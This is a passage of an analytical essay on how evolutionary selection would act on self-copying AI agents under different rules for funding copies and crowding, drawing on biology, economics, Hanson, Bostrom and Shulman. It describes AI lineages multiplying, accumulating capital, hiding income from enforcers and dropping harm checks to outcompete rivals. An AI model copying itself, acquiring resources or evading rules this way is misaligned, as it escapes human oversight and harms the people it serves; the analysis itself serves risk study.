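Now the type with the highest uncrowded R₀ wins, however slowly it reproduces.

Suppose that every agent starts with 10 units from its parent and earns a surplus of 10 units a day. An early copier has 20 units after one day, spends them on two copies with 10 units each, and stops. A late copier works for two days, spends its 30 units on three copies, and stops. Both obey the parent-funded rule. The early copier's lineage grows faster, quadrupling in two days while the late copier's triples, but the late copier has more offspring in its lifetime.

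The table follows 100 newly started instances of each kind for six days.

| Conditions | Early copiers on day six | Late copiers on day six |
|---|---|---|
| No crowding | 6,400 | 2,700 |
| Half of all running instances shut down each day, at random | 100 | 42 |
| Half of all new copies fail at the start and lose their endowment | 100 | 338 |
| Two thirds of all new copies fail at the start and lose their endowment | 9 | 100 |

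Random shutdowns reduce the numbers of early and late copiers by the same factor, 64 over the six days, so early copiers keep their lead. Failures at startup hurt early copiers more, because they start new generations twice as often. Late copiers grow faster only when more than a quarter of new copies fail.

Real crowding could take either form. If it raises the price of computing, it may drive old and new instances out of business at similar rates. If customers stay with agents they know, the instances that fail will mostly be new copies.

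There are also cases in between. Metz and colleagues model an animal that can mature early or wait and have a higher birth rate as an adult. If juveniles die at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time and adults at 0.5, their equations give these results:

- If crowding adds the same death rate at all ages, the best age to mature is about 3.6.
- If crowding only kills adults or only lowers their birth rate, the best age is 5.
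- If crowding only kills juveniles, the best age is about 3.2.

The last result differs from the agent example, in which failures among new copies favoured waiting, because the juveniles remain in danger until they mature. Waiting therefore exposes them for longer, whereas a new agent faces a single risk at the start. A copy that could lose its place on any day before its first payment would be more like the juveniles.

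Pianka's table is therefore wrong even about crowded populations. According to *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Pianka correctly listed the traits that raise r. But he was wrong to assign the opposite traits to K-selected species, because early reproduction and small size can also evolve in stable, crowded populations where many individuals die.

### Crashes and growing supplies

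Martin and Steinsaltz compare a fast type and a slow type that have the same number of offspring in a lifetime, though the fast type reproduces and dies sooner. They find that the fast type gains while resources are plentiful. Once the population reaches its carrying capacity, random births and deaths tend to favour the slow type. If nothing disturbed the population, selection would keep pushing towards slower lives until it reached a physical limit. But few populations stay at their carrying capacity for long.

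Mass deaths favour faster copying. Suppose the two types are equally common, the fast type is 10% faster, and a catastrophe kills 90% of both. The survivors then have plenty of resources, and by the time the population has recovered, the fast type's share has risen from 50% to about 55%. If catastrophes kill both types at the same rate, selection favours an intermediate speed proportional to the square root of how often they happen, so four times as many catastrophes would double it.

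For agents, an outage or a mass deletion could have the same effect. So could new data centres, which give existing instances room to multiply without removing any of them. As long as new computing capacity arrives faster than agents can fill it, early copiers can keep gaining even if every parent pays for its copies.

When the supply of resources rises and then falls again, the fast type can lose what it gained. It shrinks sooner when there are too many individuals for the resources, because it dies sooner. In Martin and Steinsaltz's model, its losses during a gradual decline roughly cancel its gains during an equal expansion. *Evolutionary dynamics in populations with fluctuating size* (2019) likewise gives a trait separate advantages in growth, in decline and at equilibrium, and combines them into one overall effect. There is some experimental support for such trade-offs. In *A fitness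 trade-off between seasons causes multigenerational cycles*, Betini, McAdam and colleagues report one in fruit flies that they exposed to seasonal changes in resources for 58 generations.

These models apply to agents only if copying sooner also means stopping sooner. If an agent can copy twice as often and still run just as long, it has more lifetime offspring as well as a higher growth rate. In Martin and Steinsaltz's basic model, which leaves out chance and catastrophes, the type with more lifetime offspring takes over even at carrying capacity.

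### Four combinations of funding and crowding

Whether parents pay for their copies and whether computing is scarce can vary independently, which gives four cases. The table combines results from the examples and models above. Nobody has yet compared the four cases in a population of agents.

| | Supply of computing keeps expanding | Supply of computing is fixed and fully used |
|---|---|---|
| **Common pool** | Fast copiers gain instances and computing at the expense of others. Wasteful instances can survive. | Instances that need the most computing fail first. Among the rest, fast copiers keep gaining if shutdowns are random, and stop gaining if the operator refuses new copies. |
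| **Parent pays** | Copying takes nothing from other lineages, but those that earn and copy early grow faster. | Waste reduces a lineage's own budget. Early copiers win if crowding affects all instances equally. Late copiers can win if it mainly affects new copies and waiting lets them make more. |

Moving from the top row to the bottom removes the subsidy for copying but does not make early copying a disadvantage in either column. Moving from left to right penalises waste but slows copying only under some forms of crowding.

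An operator who wanted slower copying could therefore change what happens when the machines fill up, as well as who pays for copies. Random shutdowns eliminate slow copiers, whereas refusing new copies when the machines are full spares them. But refusing new copies also protects whichever lineages filled the machines first. In the example at the start of this section, the fast copiers would keep 990 of the 1,000 places, so an operator who wanted to protect slow copiers would have to limit new copies well before the machines were full.

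## What is selected instead: earning, thrift and reinvestment

Agents that pay for their own copies can still make many of them if the copies earn more than they cost. Lineages then differ in how much their instances earn, how much they cost to run and how much of the surplus they spend on new copies. Selection can act on these differences if copies inherit them.

### Reinvesting the surplus

The growth rate r from the section on endowments applies to a lineage that spends its entire surplus on copies. A lineage that spends only a fraction a of its surplus on copies grows at a × r.

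Suppose two lineages start with equal capital and their instances earn the same return r on capital per period. One spends its whole surplus on copies, while the other pays half to its human owner and spends the rest on copies. If both reinvest continuously, the first has e^(rt/2) times as much capital as the second after t periods.

| Capital per instance | Growth rate r | Periods until the full reinvestor is 100 times richer | Times its capital has doubled by then |
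|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 7.4 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 20.5 | 13.3 |

If the lineages reinvest only at the end of each period, as in the earlier tables, the top row takes 14 periods and the bottom row 27.

Requiring parents to give each copy 400 units instead of 16 therefore slows this selection a good deal but doesn't reverse it. The requirement also doesn't change how far selection gets for a given amount of growth. Each time the full reinvestor doubles, the half reinvestor grows by a factor of 1.41, whatever the endowment.

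Here the full reinvestor ends up with 99% of both the instances and the computing. In the earlier example with divided claims, the fast copiers reached 97% of the instances but never held more than half the computing.

This is still selection for copying in one respect, because a profitable agent that declines to copy falls far behind rivals that do, even when nobody subsidises them. Suppose each instance earns 10√k. A lineage that keeps its 400 units in a single instance and adds every surplus to that instance's capital has about 1,700 units after five periods. A lineage that splits the same 400 units among twenty-five instances and spends its surplus on more copies has about 23,000.

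Raising earnings usually matters more than cutting running costs. An instance with 16 units earns 40 and costs 20 to run. Earning 10% more would raise its surplus by 20%, while cutting its running costs by 10% would raise it by 10%.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

Economists have asked a similar question about firms and investors. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets keep the firms that make profits, whether or not anyone at those firms understands why. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

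Lawrence Blume and David Easley turned the idea into a formal model of an asset market in a 1992 paper, "Evolution and Market Behavior". They summarise the result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). In the model, one of several outcomes occurs on each date, and each outcome has an asset that pays one unit if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Every trader has a savings rule, which determines how much of their wealth they invest, and a portfolio rule, which determines how they divide it among the assets. The traders' demand sets the prices.

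If one trader's rules give a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's, that trader eventually holds all the wealth. A trader achieves the highest rate by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the money in proportion to the true probabilities of the outcomes. Gamblers call this way of dividing money the Kelly rule.

For example, suppose outcome A occurs on 60% of days and B on the rest. An accurate trader puts 60% of their savings on A. If everyone saves the same fraction, this trader's wealth grows on average by about 2% a day relative to that of someone who splits their savings evenly between A and B, and by about 36% a day relative to that of someone who puts 90% on A.

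Saving can make up for bad forecasts. In a longer survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index that combines patience and accuracy. For traders with logarithmic utility (who value each percentage gain equally), it is

index = ln(fraction saved) − Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the trader's estimate. Traders vanish if anyone else has a higher index. An accurate trader who saves 95% of their wealth each day has an index of −0.051. A trader who wrongly thinks the odds are even but saves 98% has −0.040. The mistaken trader therefore ends up with the wealth, although it takes about 420 days to become a hundred times richer.

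The strategy with the highest expected return does not win. If both assets cost the same, a trader who puts everything on A can expect a 20% gain each day but loses everything the first time B occurs. A lineage of agents might avoid this by spreading its bets. If 1,000 copies each stake their budgets on separate gambles with a 60% chance of doubling the money, the lineage grows by about 20% a day. If they all make the same gamble, the lineage has a 40% chance of dying out that day. Exact copies may well reason and choose alike, so selection could favour caution among them, but this is an inference.

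Later work added several qualifications. The index decides survival when traders can bet on every outcome and total resources stay within fixed bounds. If resources grow without limit, traders' attitudes to risk can also matter. If traders cannot bet on every outcome, optimists may bid up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders prefer to spend their money now. The accurate traders then save too little to survive, although their choices are sensible by their own standards. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) notes that the securities on offer in such markets affect which beliefs survive. LeBaron (2010) simulated a market in which wealth flowed to the best forecasting rules when all investors had logarithmic utility, but to quite poor ones otherwise.

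Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study competition between learning algorithms. They measure each algorithm's *regret*, which is how far the logarithm of its wealth lags behind that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. To survive, an algorithm must keep its regret within a constant of every competitor's. An algorithm whose regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds is a very good learner by the usual standard, yet after 1,000 rounds it could have a thousandth of the wealth of a rival that updates by Bayes' rule on a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. But if the list omits the truth, or the updates contain tiny random errors, the Bayesian algorithm vanishes instead.

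Firms that fund their growth from their own earnings are a closer parallel to lineages under parent funding. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that hold more back can last indefinitely. In Blume and Easley's own model, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because each firm's profitability depends on prices that shift as its rivals grow.

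Of these results, the advantage of saving seems most likely to apply to agents, because a lineage of exact copies is much like the models' traders, who live forever and never change their rules. Whether accuracy is also an advantage depends on the market.

Humans don't seem to have evolved to save like the winning traders. Collins's *Natural selection and saving* describes a theory in which selection leads people to save at the "golden rule" rate, which maximises long-run consumption across generations. Savings rates in developed Western countries are well below that rate.

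### Wealth and surviving children in England

Before modern times, wealthy people often had more surviving children than poor people. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) found from English wills of 1585 to 1638 that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest.

In *Malthus and Darwin*, a draft chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, Gregory Clark reports from 2,731 wills that men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left £1,000 or more had over four. A man needed about 2.07 to replace himself, so the poorest group was shrinking. Since the economy barely grew, many children of the rich had to take humbler occupations than their parents.

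Omissions from wills probably don't explain why poorer men appear to have had fewer children. Families were much more likely to omit daughters than sons, so omissions would have raised the ratio of sons to daughters. The wills name 1.04 sons per daughter, almost exactly the 1.03 expected with no omissions. Richer men were also more likely to name at least one child.

The children of the rich started out with some wealth, since a son typically received about half as much as his father left, counting his bride's dowry. Children from the two richest groups went on to have about 50% more children each than those from the poorest group. If the whole advantage had passed down, the difference would have been close to 100%.

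In *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017) point out that members of the elite married less and were more often childless. When the researchers included the unmarried and childless, they found that the elite reproduced no faster than the lower classes, and the middle classes had the most surviving offspring. This weakens the claim that the richest reproduced most. It also fits the reinvestment calculation, in which a large surplus adds to a lineage only if someone spends it on offspring.

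Clark argues more broadly that the rich passed on habits such as thrift and hard work, which spread through the population and eventually helped cause the Industrial Revolution. He concedes that if the rich succeeded through luck or traits that children do not inherit, their success would have had no lasting effect on people's character. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, accepts that the rich had more surviving children, as was common in pre-industrial societies, but doubts that the habits could have lasted. In modern studies, the average correlation between parents and children on personality measures is 0.13. If children learn such traits only from their parents, the correlation between grandparents and grandchildren is 0.13², or 0.017. Genetic transmission would preserve a little more, but the resemblance would still almost disappear within a century.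 Personality also explains only about 4% of the differences in people's earnings.

This is a strong objection to Clark's thesis, but it is weak when applied to the same process in agents, because they can copy their instructions exactly. Even if the correlation between parent and copy were only 0.99, the correlation between an agent and its descendant fifty generations later would still be about 0.6. Luck remains a complication, since a lineage can grow rich by chance and pass on the money without any habit of making it.

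### Parents who invest in each child

Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, model selection on one particular trait, how much parents care about their children's skills as well as their number. Each parent chooses consumption c, a number of children n and a level of skill h for each child, so as to maximise

(1 − γ) ln c + γ (ln n + β ln h)

Everyone puts the same weight, γ, on children, but the weight on skill, β, differs between lineages, and each child inherits it unchanged from a single parent. Galor and Moav call parents with a high β the "quality type" and those with a low β the "quantity type". Raising children takes time, and educating them takes more. Parents must first work long enough to feed themselves, and while they are poor, they spend all their remaining time on children.

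Suppose a quantity-type parent has to work 80% of the time to survive. Each child takes 20% of its time, so it can raise one. A quality-type parent spends 30% of its time on each child but earns 20% more per hour because of its own upbringing. It needs to work only 67% of the time to survive, which leaves enough time for 1.1 children. The quality type therefore spreads, although each of its children takes 50% more time to raise.

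Now suppose that everyone becomes much richer, and all parents spend half their time on children. Parents of the quantity type have 2.5 children each and those of the quality type 1.7, so the advantage reverses. Galor and Moav argue that poverty made the quality type more common over thousands of years, that its skills sped up technological progress, and that the resulting prosperity gave the advantage back to the quantity type.

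This is speculative as history. Galor and Moav say that the available data make it hard to confirm that investment in skills rose gradually before the Industrial Revolution. A simulation in *Economic growth and evolution* produced long stagnation followed by rapid growth, which shows that the mechanism could generate this pattern but not that it did. Bowles's point about inheritance also counts against the model, since real children do not inherit their parents' preferences unchanged.

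Exact copies come much closer to that assumption. But the reversal depends on children taking up their parents' time, so a parent with higher wages gives up more income for each child. A copy requires computing power instead, and an agent that earns more can buy more of it. Agents that fund their copies well and earn more as a result could therefore keep their advantage even when everyone is rich.

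### When copies earn only their running cost

In a crowded population, pay falls or computing gets more expensive until a typical copy earns just enough to keep running. Shulman and Bostrom predict this fall in wages, and add that older digital minds, which do less work with the same hardware, may not earn enough to cover their costs.

Suppose crowding cuts the earnings of an instance with 16 units of capital from 40 to 20, which just covers its running cost. Some lucky instances will still make copies and others will fail, but on average new copying stops.

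Selection continues, however. Suppose a variant does the same work for 18 units. Its surplus of 2 units lets it grow by 12.5% per period, so at first it doubles about every six periods. As it spreads, earnings fall towards 18. The older instances then lose 2 units per period and use up their capital in eight periods.

If the variant is cheaper because it has a better algorithm, little is lost. But the older agents may have spent those 2 units checking whether their work would harm anyone besides the customer, a check the variant skips. When instances earned 40, the check would have reduced growth from 1.38 to 1.25. At subsistence, which lineage survives depends on it. The same applies to anything an agent does that nobody pays for.

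Participants in the *Superintelligence 18* thread argue about how far this goes. One imagines digital workers that are poor but free from pain, hunger and sickness, with surroundings that humans would find luxurious. Another replies that workers who are completely indifferent to comfort would outcompete any that let it distract them from the job. The response is that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. In the example above, comfort would last if it cost nothing, but not if it cost even a little more than it added to a worker's earnings.

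### Hanson's and Bostrom's verdicts

Bostrom's fear that selection could leave nobody conscious also applies to selection for earning. According to the summary that opens the thread, he argues in *Superintelligence* that consciousness and valuable experiences may not be the most effective means of earning wages, so Earth could end up with an advanced civilisation "with nobody there to benefit". He adds that good things which evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions.

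Hanson compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown their children. He writes that foragers criticised how farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial life. He advises critics to look closely at the new era from its residents' point of view, including what the residents enjoy and are proud of, before deciding that it betrays their own values. If critics still reject it, he says he cannot confidently tell them they are wrong.

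Hanson's advice assumes that the residents enjoy things, which Bostrom doubts. Hanson and Bostrom may also have different stages in mind. Hanson's forecasts mostly concern uploads, which would begin with human feelings, while Bostrom asks what would remain after long selection had reshaped those minds. An agent built on a language model is not an upload, so Hanson's best reason for expecting uploads to have lives worth living does not directly apply to it. Nobody knows whether consciousness, if such agents can have it, would add to their running costs.

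### Is earning a safer target than copying?

The case for selection on earnings is that an agent that lives on its earnings must keep finding customers, whereas one that draws on a common pool can multiply without doing anything for anyone. If customers pay for work they value, the agents that spread will be the useful ones. People can also limit a lineage's growth by refusing to hire it.

But earnings are only a rough measure of usefulness. Fraud and addictive products also make money, and parent funding requires only that a copy be paid for from its parent's budget, however the parent earned the money. Hendrycks's agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" could do very well under parent funding.

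Selection on earnings also favours acquisitiveness. The lineage that paid half its surplus to its owner ended up with 1% of the combined capital, so agents that find ways to keep their profits will outgrow agents that hand them over. They may also be unusually capable, if markets favour accurate forecasts, and their resources can buy influence that a large number of copies alone would not give them. In this respect, selection for earning could be more dangerous than selection for copying under divided claims, which adds instances without changing any lineage's resources.

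This need not make humans poor. Bostrom imagines most of them as idle investors who barely get by on savings or state support. According to the thread's opening post, this is unlikely, because people who own some capital, keep it safe from theft and fraud, and do not multiply too fast should do quite well. Both views may be too simple, because people who spend part of their returns will lose some of their share of resources to lineages that reinvest everything, but their absolute wealth can still grow unless those lineages bid up the price of things humans need.

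One advantage of selecting for earnings is that governments and customers can change what pays. If every lineage had to pay half its surplus to its owner, both lineages in the first example would grow at r/2, and generosity would no longer be a handicap. The check on harm to others would also stop being a handicap if skipping it cost an agent more in fines than the 2 units it saved. But enforcement has to reach nearly everyone. If some lineages can hide their income, they will grow at the full rate, and selection will favour hiding it.

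## Conflicts of interest between a parent and its copies

A parent and its copy can disagree about how much the copy should get and who should keep what it earns. The growth calculations so far ignore this by assuming that all members of a lineage want the same thing. Biologists expect such disagreements even between mothers and their young. Their theory predicts no disagreement when the offspring are exact copies, but it is unclear whether this holds for AI agents.

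### What a parent gives up

Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, defined parental investment as any investment that improves one offspring's chance of surviving "at the cost of the parent's ability to invest in other offspring". He measured an investment by how much it reduces that ability, which can differ from both the energy it takes and the good it does. A bird that defends its brood against a predator uses little energy but may die, so Trivers counted the defence as a large investment.

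By this measure, an agent that passes its notes to a copy invests almost nothing, however useful the notes are, because it can give the same notes to the next copy. An endowment of 20 units is an investment of 20 if the copy keeps it, and less if the parent gets some of it back.

### Why offspring want more than parents give

In 1974 Trivers used this definition to explain why parents and offspring come into conflict. His explanation depends on *relatedness*, r, the chance that two relatives share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. A mother's relatedness to each of her young is one half, so selection favours mothers that stop investing in one offspring when its siblings would lose as much from the next unit of investment as that offspring would gain. But each offspring is fully related to itself and only half related to a full sibling. According to *Parent-Offspring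 Conflict*, a set of course notes from the College of the Holy Cross, an offspring should therefore demand more until its siblings lose 1/r times what it gains, which is twice as much for full siblings and four times as much for half siblings.

The earlier example of offspring size shows how large the disagreement can be. A parent has 1,000 units, an offspring with s units succeeds with probability 1 − 10/s, and the parent does best by giving each one 20 units. An extra unit for one offspring then costs the others 1/40 of a success, and raises its own chance by about 10/s². The parent stops where 10/s² = 1/40. The offspring would stop where 10/s² = r/40, which gives

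s = 20/√r

| Weight on siblings, r | Units the offspring favours | Its chance of success | Successes its siblings lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 1/2 (full siblings) | 28 | 65% | 0.2 |
| 1/4 (half siblings) | 40 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 95% | 4.5 |
| 0 | All 1,000 | 99% | 24.5 |

At 28 units, one more unit would raise a full sibling's chance of success by 1.25 percentage points and lower the others' chances by a combined 2.5 points, twice as much.

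The theory predicts what each side should want, but not which side will get it. A chick can beg for food, but a lizard embryo cannot get more yolk once its mother has left. A copy likewise cannot influence its endowment before it exists, so any conflict is likely to start later, over further payments from the parent or repayments to it.

### Identical instructions, different interests

For exact copies, r is 1, and parent and offspring both favour 20 units. An inherited instruction to take resources from siblings could not spread by doing so, because the siblings would have the same instruction.

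A copy that changes to take more units than its siblings could do better for a while. Suppose one copy takes 200 units. Its chance of success rises from 50% to 95%, while the parent's expected number of successful copies falls from 25 to about 21, so the altered copy makes up 4.5% of the expected successes instead of 2%. But its own copies inherit the change. Once it has 1,000 units to spend, it can make only five copies at 200 units each, for an expected 4.75 successes, compared with 25 for a parent whose copies take less.

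The biologist Richard Alexander thought that selfish offspring would not spread in animals, because they would have selfish offspring of their own. Richard Dawkins agreed that this was a disadvantage, but replied that selfishness could still spread if the selfish offspring gained at least half of what its close relatives lost. His reply is weaker for agents that copy their instructions exactly, because a selfish copy has to gain more than its relatives lose.

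The analysis so far concerns what selection favours over many generations, but an agent's behaviour today depends on the goals it has from its training and instructions. Two copies with the goal "reduce deaths from malaria" want the same thing, while two copies with the goal "increase my balance" want different things, because "my" refers to a different account for each copy. Bostrom and Shulman call goals like the malaria one non-indexical, and note that copying an AI with such goals produces a population of identically motivated agents. When the table is applied to agents' current goals, r stands for the weight a copy gives to its siblings' success. The malaria agents then belong in the top row and the balance agents in the bottom one, although both pairs are exact copies.

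Experiments with language models also suggest that being identical does not guarantee cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game, with every agent in a group running the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor and 1.37 to the other six combined. An agent should therefore contribute everything if it values the others' tokens at more than 56% of its own, and nothing if it values them at less.

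Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and none were free riders, defined as agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer. Agents running o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 on average, and 69% were free riders. The agents could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another, which complicates the comparison. They saw only anonymous information about each other, so they may not have known that they faced the same model.

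Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that they were playing against themselves, although the opponent was really a different model. In the first experiment, four models instructed to maximise their own payoff gave 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round, out of 10, than when they were told the opponent was "another AI agent". When instructed to put collective welfare first, they gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and stopped asking for reasons. The differences shrank to less than 0.7 points and went in both directions. So these models had no stable tendency to favour supposed copies of themselves, and prompt wording mattered at least as much as the opponent's stated identity.

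### Superorganisms and copy clans

Selection might still produce agents that care about their copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that it would do so among uploads. He uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when it got tired. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks, but uploads that cared about their own survival would resist deletion. Once wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for that hardware.

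Parents would also have a reason to make their copies cooperate. If A makes B and C and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C care equally about each other. An agent can influence this by writing its copies' instructions, whereas a bird can do little to stop its chicks from fighting. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from uploads to intelligent programs in general.

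Hanson disagrees, arguing in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains at lower cost. Copies can agree to terms before they exist, for instance that each starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to run. This is close to budget division with no rescue. He also doubts that copies can easily keep the same values. Adapting to different jobs may change their values as well as their skills, and somebody would have to detect and correct the differences. Replacing them with fresh copies of one saved state would remove the differences, but would also discard what they had learned.

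Hanson calls all the copies of one original a *copy clan*. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he grants that such clans have stronger reasons to cooperate than families do. But he expects firms and cities to avoid relying on any one clan, because its members might favour each other over their employer. Industrial societies weakened family clans for similar reasons.

Shulman's method looks easy to use with agents built on language models, since starting a temporary helper and stopping it after its task is already routine. But long-running agents accumulate their own notes and may diverge as Hanson describes. Short-lived copies seem likely to stay closer to their parents' aims than permanent ones, though neither Shulman nor Hanson tested this.

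### Copies that pool their money

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Hanson's *Age of Em* quotes Hanson calling copy clans "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". In one of the review's examples, thousands of copies pool their savings for retirement, and then all but one, chosen at random, disappear. This is the reverse of copying, since the clan's headcount falls sharply while its resources stay the same.

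Pooling also makes it cheaper to have many copies. In the earlier example with irregular income, a parent that divides 12 units among twelve separate copies can expect four of them to last, so each lasting copy costs 3 units. If the twelve share one account, it has less than a 1% chance of ever running out, so nearly all of them last and each costs about 1 unit. This works only if the copies' good and bad days are independent, because pooling gains them nothing when all twelve do well or badly together.

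A minimum endowment does little to restrain copies that share their parent's goal. The rule can require each copy to have 64 units in its own name, but such a copy will voluntarily lend the money back or spend it on a sibling. To enforce the minimum, an operator would have to block gifts and loans between relatives as well as withdrawals by the parent.

A shared goal can also make a lineage copy less. Shulman notes that an improved upload that copied itself as much as possible would drive its own wages down to subsistence, whereas a superorganism could limit its copying and keep its profits. Suppose ten instances sell the same service at a surplus of 20 units each, and each extra instance lowers every instance's surplus by 1.2 units. If they maximise their combined surplus, they stop at 13 instances, which earn 213 units in total. If each parent counts only its own earnings and those of its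 next copy, copying continues up to 25 instances, which earn 50 units in total. Parent funding doesn't prevent the extra copying, because the parent pays for the copy's computing but not for the earnings its relatives lose.

### Gifts, loans and claims on earnings

A parent with aims of its own may not want to give a copy the endowment that would be best for the lineage. It can give too little, lend the money, or claim part of what the copy earns. The parent's net cost is what it pays out minus what it expects to get back. In the table, a copy with 20 units succeeds half the time, one with 12.5 units succeeds a fifth of the time, and only successful copies repay anything.

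| Arrangement | Parent pays out | Parent expects back | Real price per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift of 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gift of 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Interest-free loan of 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan of 20, repaid as 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Endowment of 20 and a claim to 50 from later earnings | 20 | 25 | −5 |

A parent that wants its copies to last does worse with the smaller gift, because it then spends 62.5 units per successful copy instead of 40. The smaller gift makes sense only for a parent that gains from the number of copies, whether or not they last, such as one collecting votes.

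A parent that cares only about its own balance will not make gifts. If the rule allows only gifts, such parents don't copy, and the agents that spread are those that value having copies or are simply instructed to make them. A loan costs the parent less than a gift, and in the last row even a selfish parent gains 5 units per copy. The lender's actual gain may be smaller, because a copy in debt has less to live on and may fail more often.

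A founder has a stronger motive to press its copies to copy themselves when claims on income pass up through the generations. Suppose every instance makes two copies and has a surplus of 20 units per period, and each copy pays its parent half of that surplus and half of whatever its own copies pay it. The second generation has twice as many members as the first, but half as much of each member's surplus reaches the founder. Each generation therefore adds 20 units to the founder's income, and after ten generations the founder receives 200 units per period.

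Within a lineage, these payments only move money from one member to another. If every instance has the same capital and the lineage reinvests all its surplus, it grows at the same rate whoever holds the surplus. Loans and claims affect selection by changing which parents choose to copy and how soon they can afford to copy again. A regulator who wanted a minimum endowment to be a real cost could subtract what the copy owes from what it holds. A copy with 20 units and a debt of 20 would then count as having nothing. In Hanson's loan example, copies owe the price of their own hardware and start with what he calls a "negative initial endowment".

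### Compliant copies

Bostrom and Shulman worry about copies that accept such terms too readily. They write that if there is demand for compliance, an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". So they don't think informed consent is always enough to protect AIs, even those as capable as a human adult.

Hanson describes how a market could produce this result. If an upload who works as a contract lawyer is willing to make copies as long as they can earn her minimum income, she will keep making them until wages fall to that minimum. The lawyer with the lowest minimum displaces the others, and a large fraction of the profession ends up as copies of her. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson does not consider these copies victims, because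 he expects them to value their lives.

If agents must pay for their own copies, an agent so compliant that it hands its whole surplus to an employer has no money left to make any. But an agent that works for very little can still multiply if it spends its earnings on copies, and so can a parent that takes its copies' earnings and uses them to make more.

A minimum endowment would let each copy refuse bad work. With 20 units and a running cost of 1 unit a day, a copy could turn down every offer for 20 days. With 1,000 units earning 0.1% a day, the return would cover its running cost and it would never need to work, but few parents could afford to make many such copies. Poorer parents could not make copies at all, even if those copies would have had good lives.

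The endowment also helps only a copy that is willing to use it. A compliant copy may give the money back when its parent asks, or leave it untouched and keep working on the same terms. A ban on signing the endowment away and a cap on the share of its earnings that others can claim would keep the money from going back to the parent, but wouldn't get the copy to use it. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on reproduction that stop anyone from making minds whose lives would not be good enough, either because others would treat them badly or because of how they are made. They also say people should try not to make a mind that will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. A minimum endowment cannot change how a copy is made, though it may improve how others treat it.

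As another safeguard against harmful changes to a mind, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of it approve or veto them. This could stop a parent from making its copies more obedient than itself. It would not help in the case they describe, where the original is already that obedient.

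## Simulations in which reproduction has a price

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what a birth costs, who pays for it and what the newborn gets. The experimenter can then observe how a funding rule affects a population over many generations, which is rarely possible with animals or human families. Researchers have bred self-copying computer programs since about 1990 and, more recently, small language models.

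### Processor time as a common pool

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that claims a block of free memory and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. Random errors occasionally alter the copies, and later generations inherit the changes, including those that affect how quickly a program copies itself.

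Copying takes about 800 steps of the parent's processor time, but the parent doesn't supply the time the newborn needs to run. The operating system creates a virtual processor for each newborn and adds it to a queue of programs that take turns on the real one, so every birth makes all the other programs wait longer. The programs also share memory. Once it is 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, generally the oldest first, although those that make many errors are deleted sooner.

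Ray could choose how long each program's turn on the processor lasted. Suppose two lineages each occupy 3,600 instructions of memory, one with 45 programs of 80 instructions and the other with 80 programs of 45. If every program gets an equal turn, the lineage of small programs gets 78% more processor time. If turns are proportional to program size, the two lineages get the same amount, so a lineage gains no time by dividing its memory among more programs.

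Small programs proliferated when turns favoured them. When turns favoured large programs, sizes usually rose to several hundred instructions, and in one run passed 23,000. When turns were proportional to size, programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps and then jumped to between 400 and 800. This is good evidence that the rule for allocating processor time affects which copiers spread. But Ray never made parents supply their offspring's processor time, and even with proportional turns a lineage could gain memory at the expense of others by copying faster.

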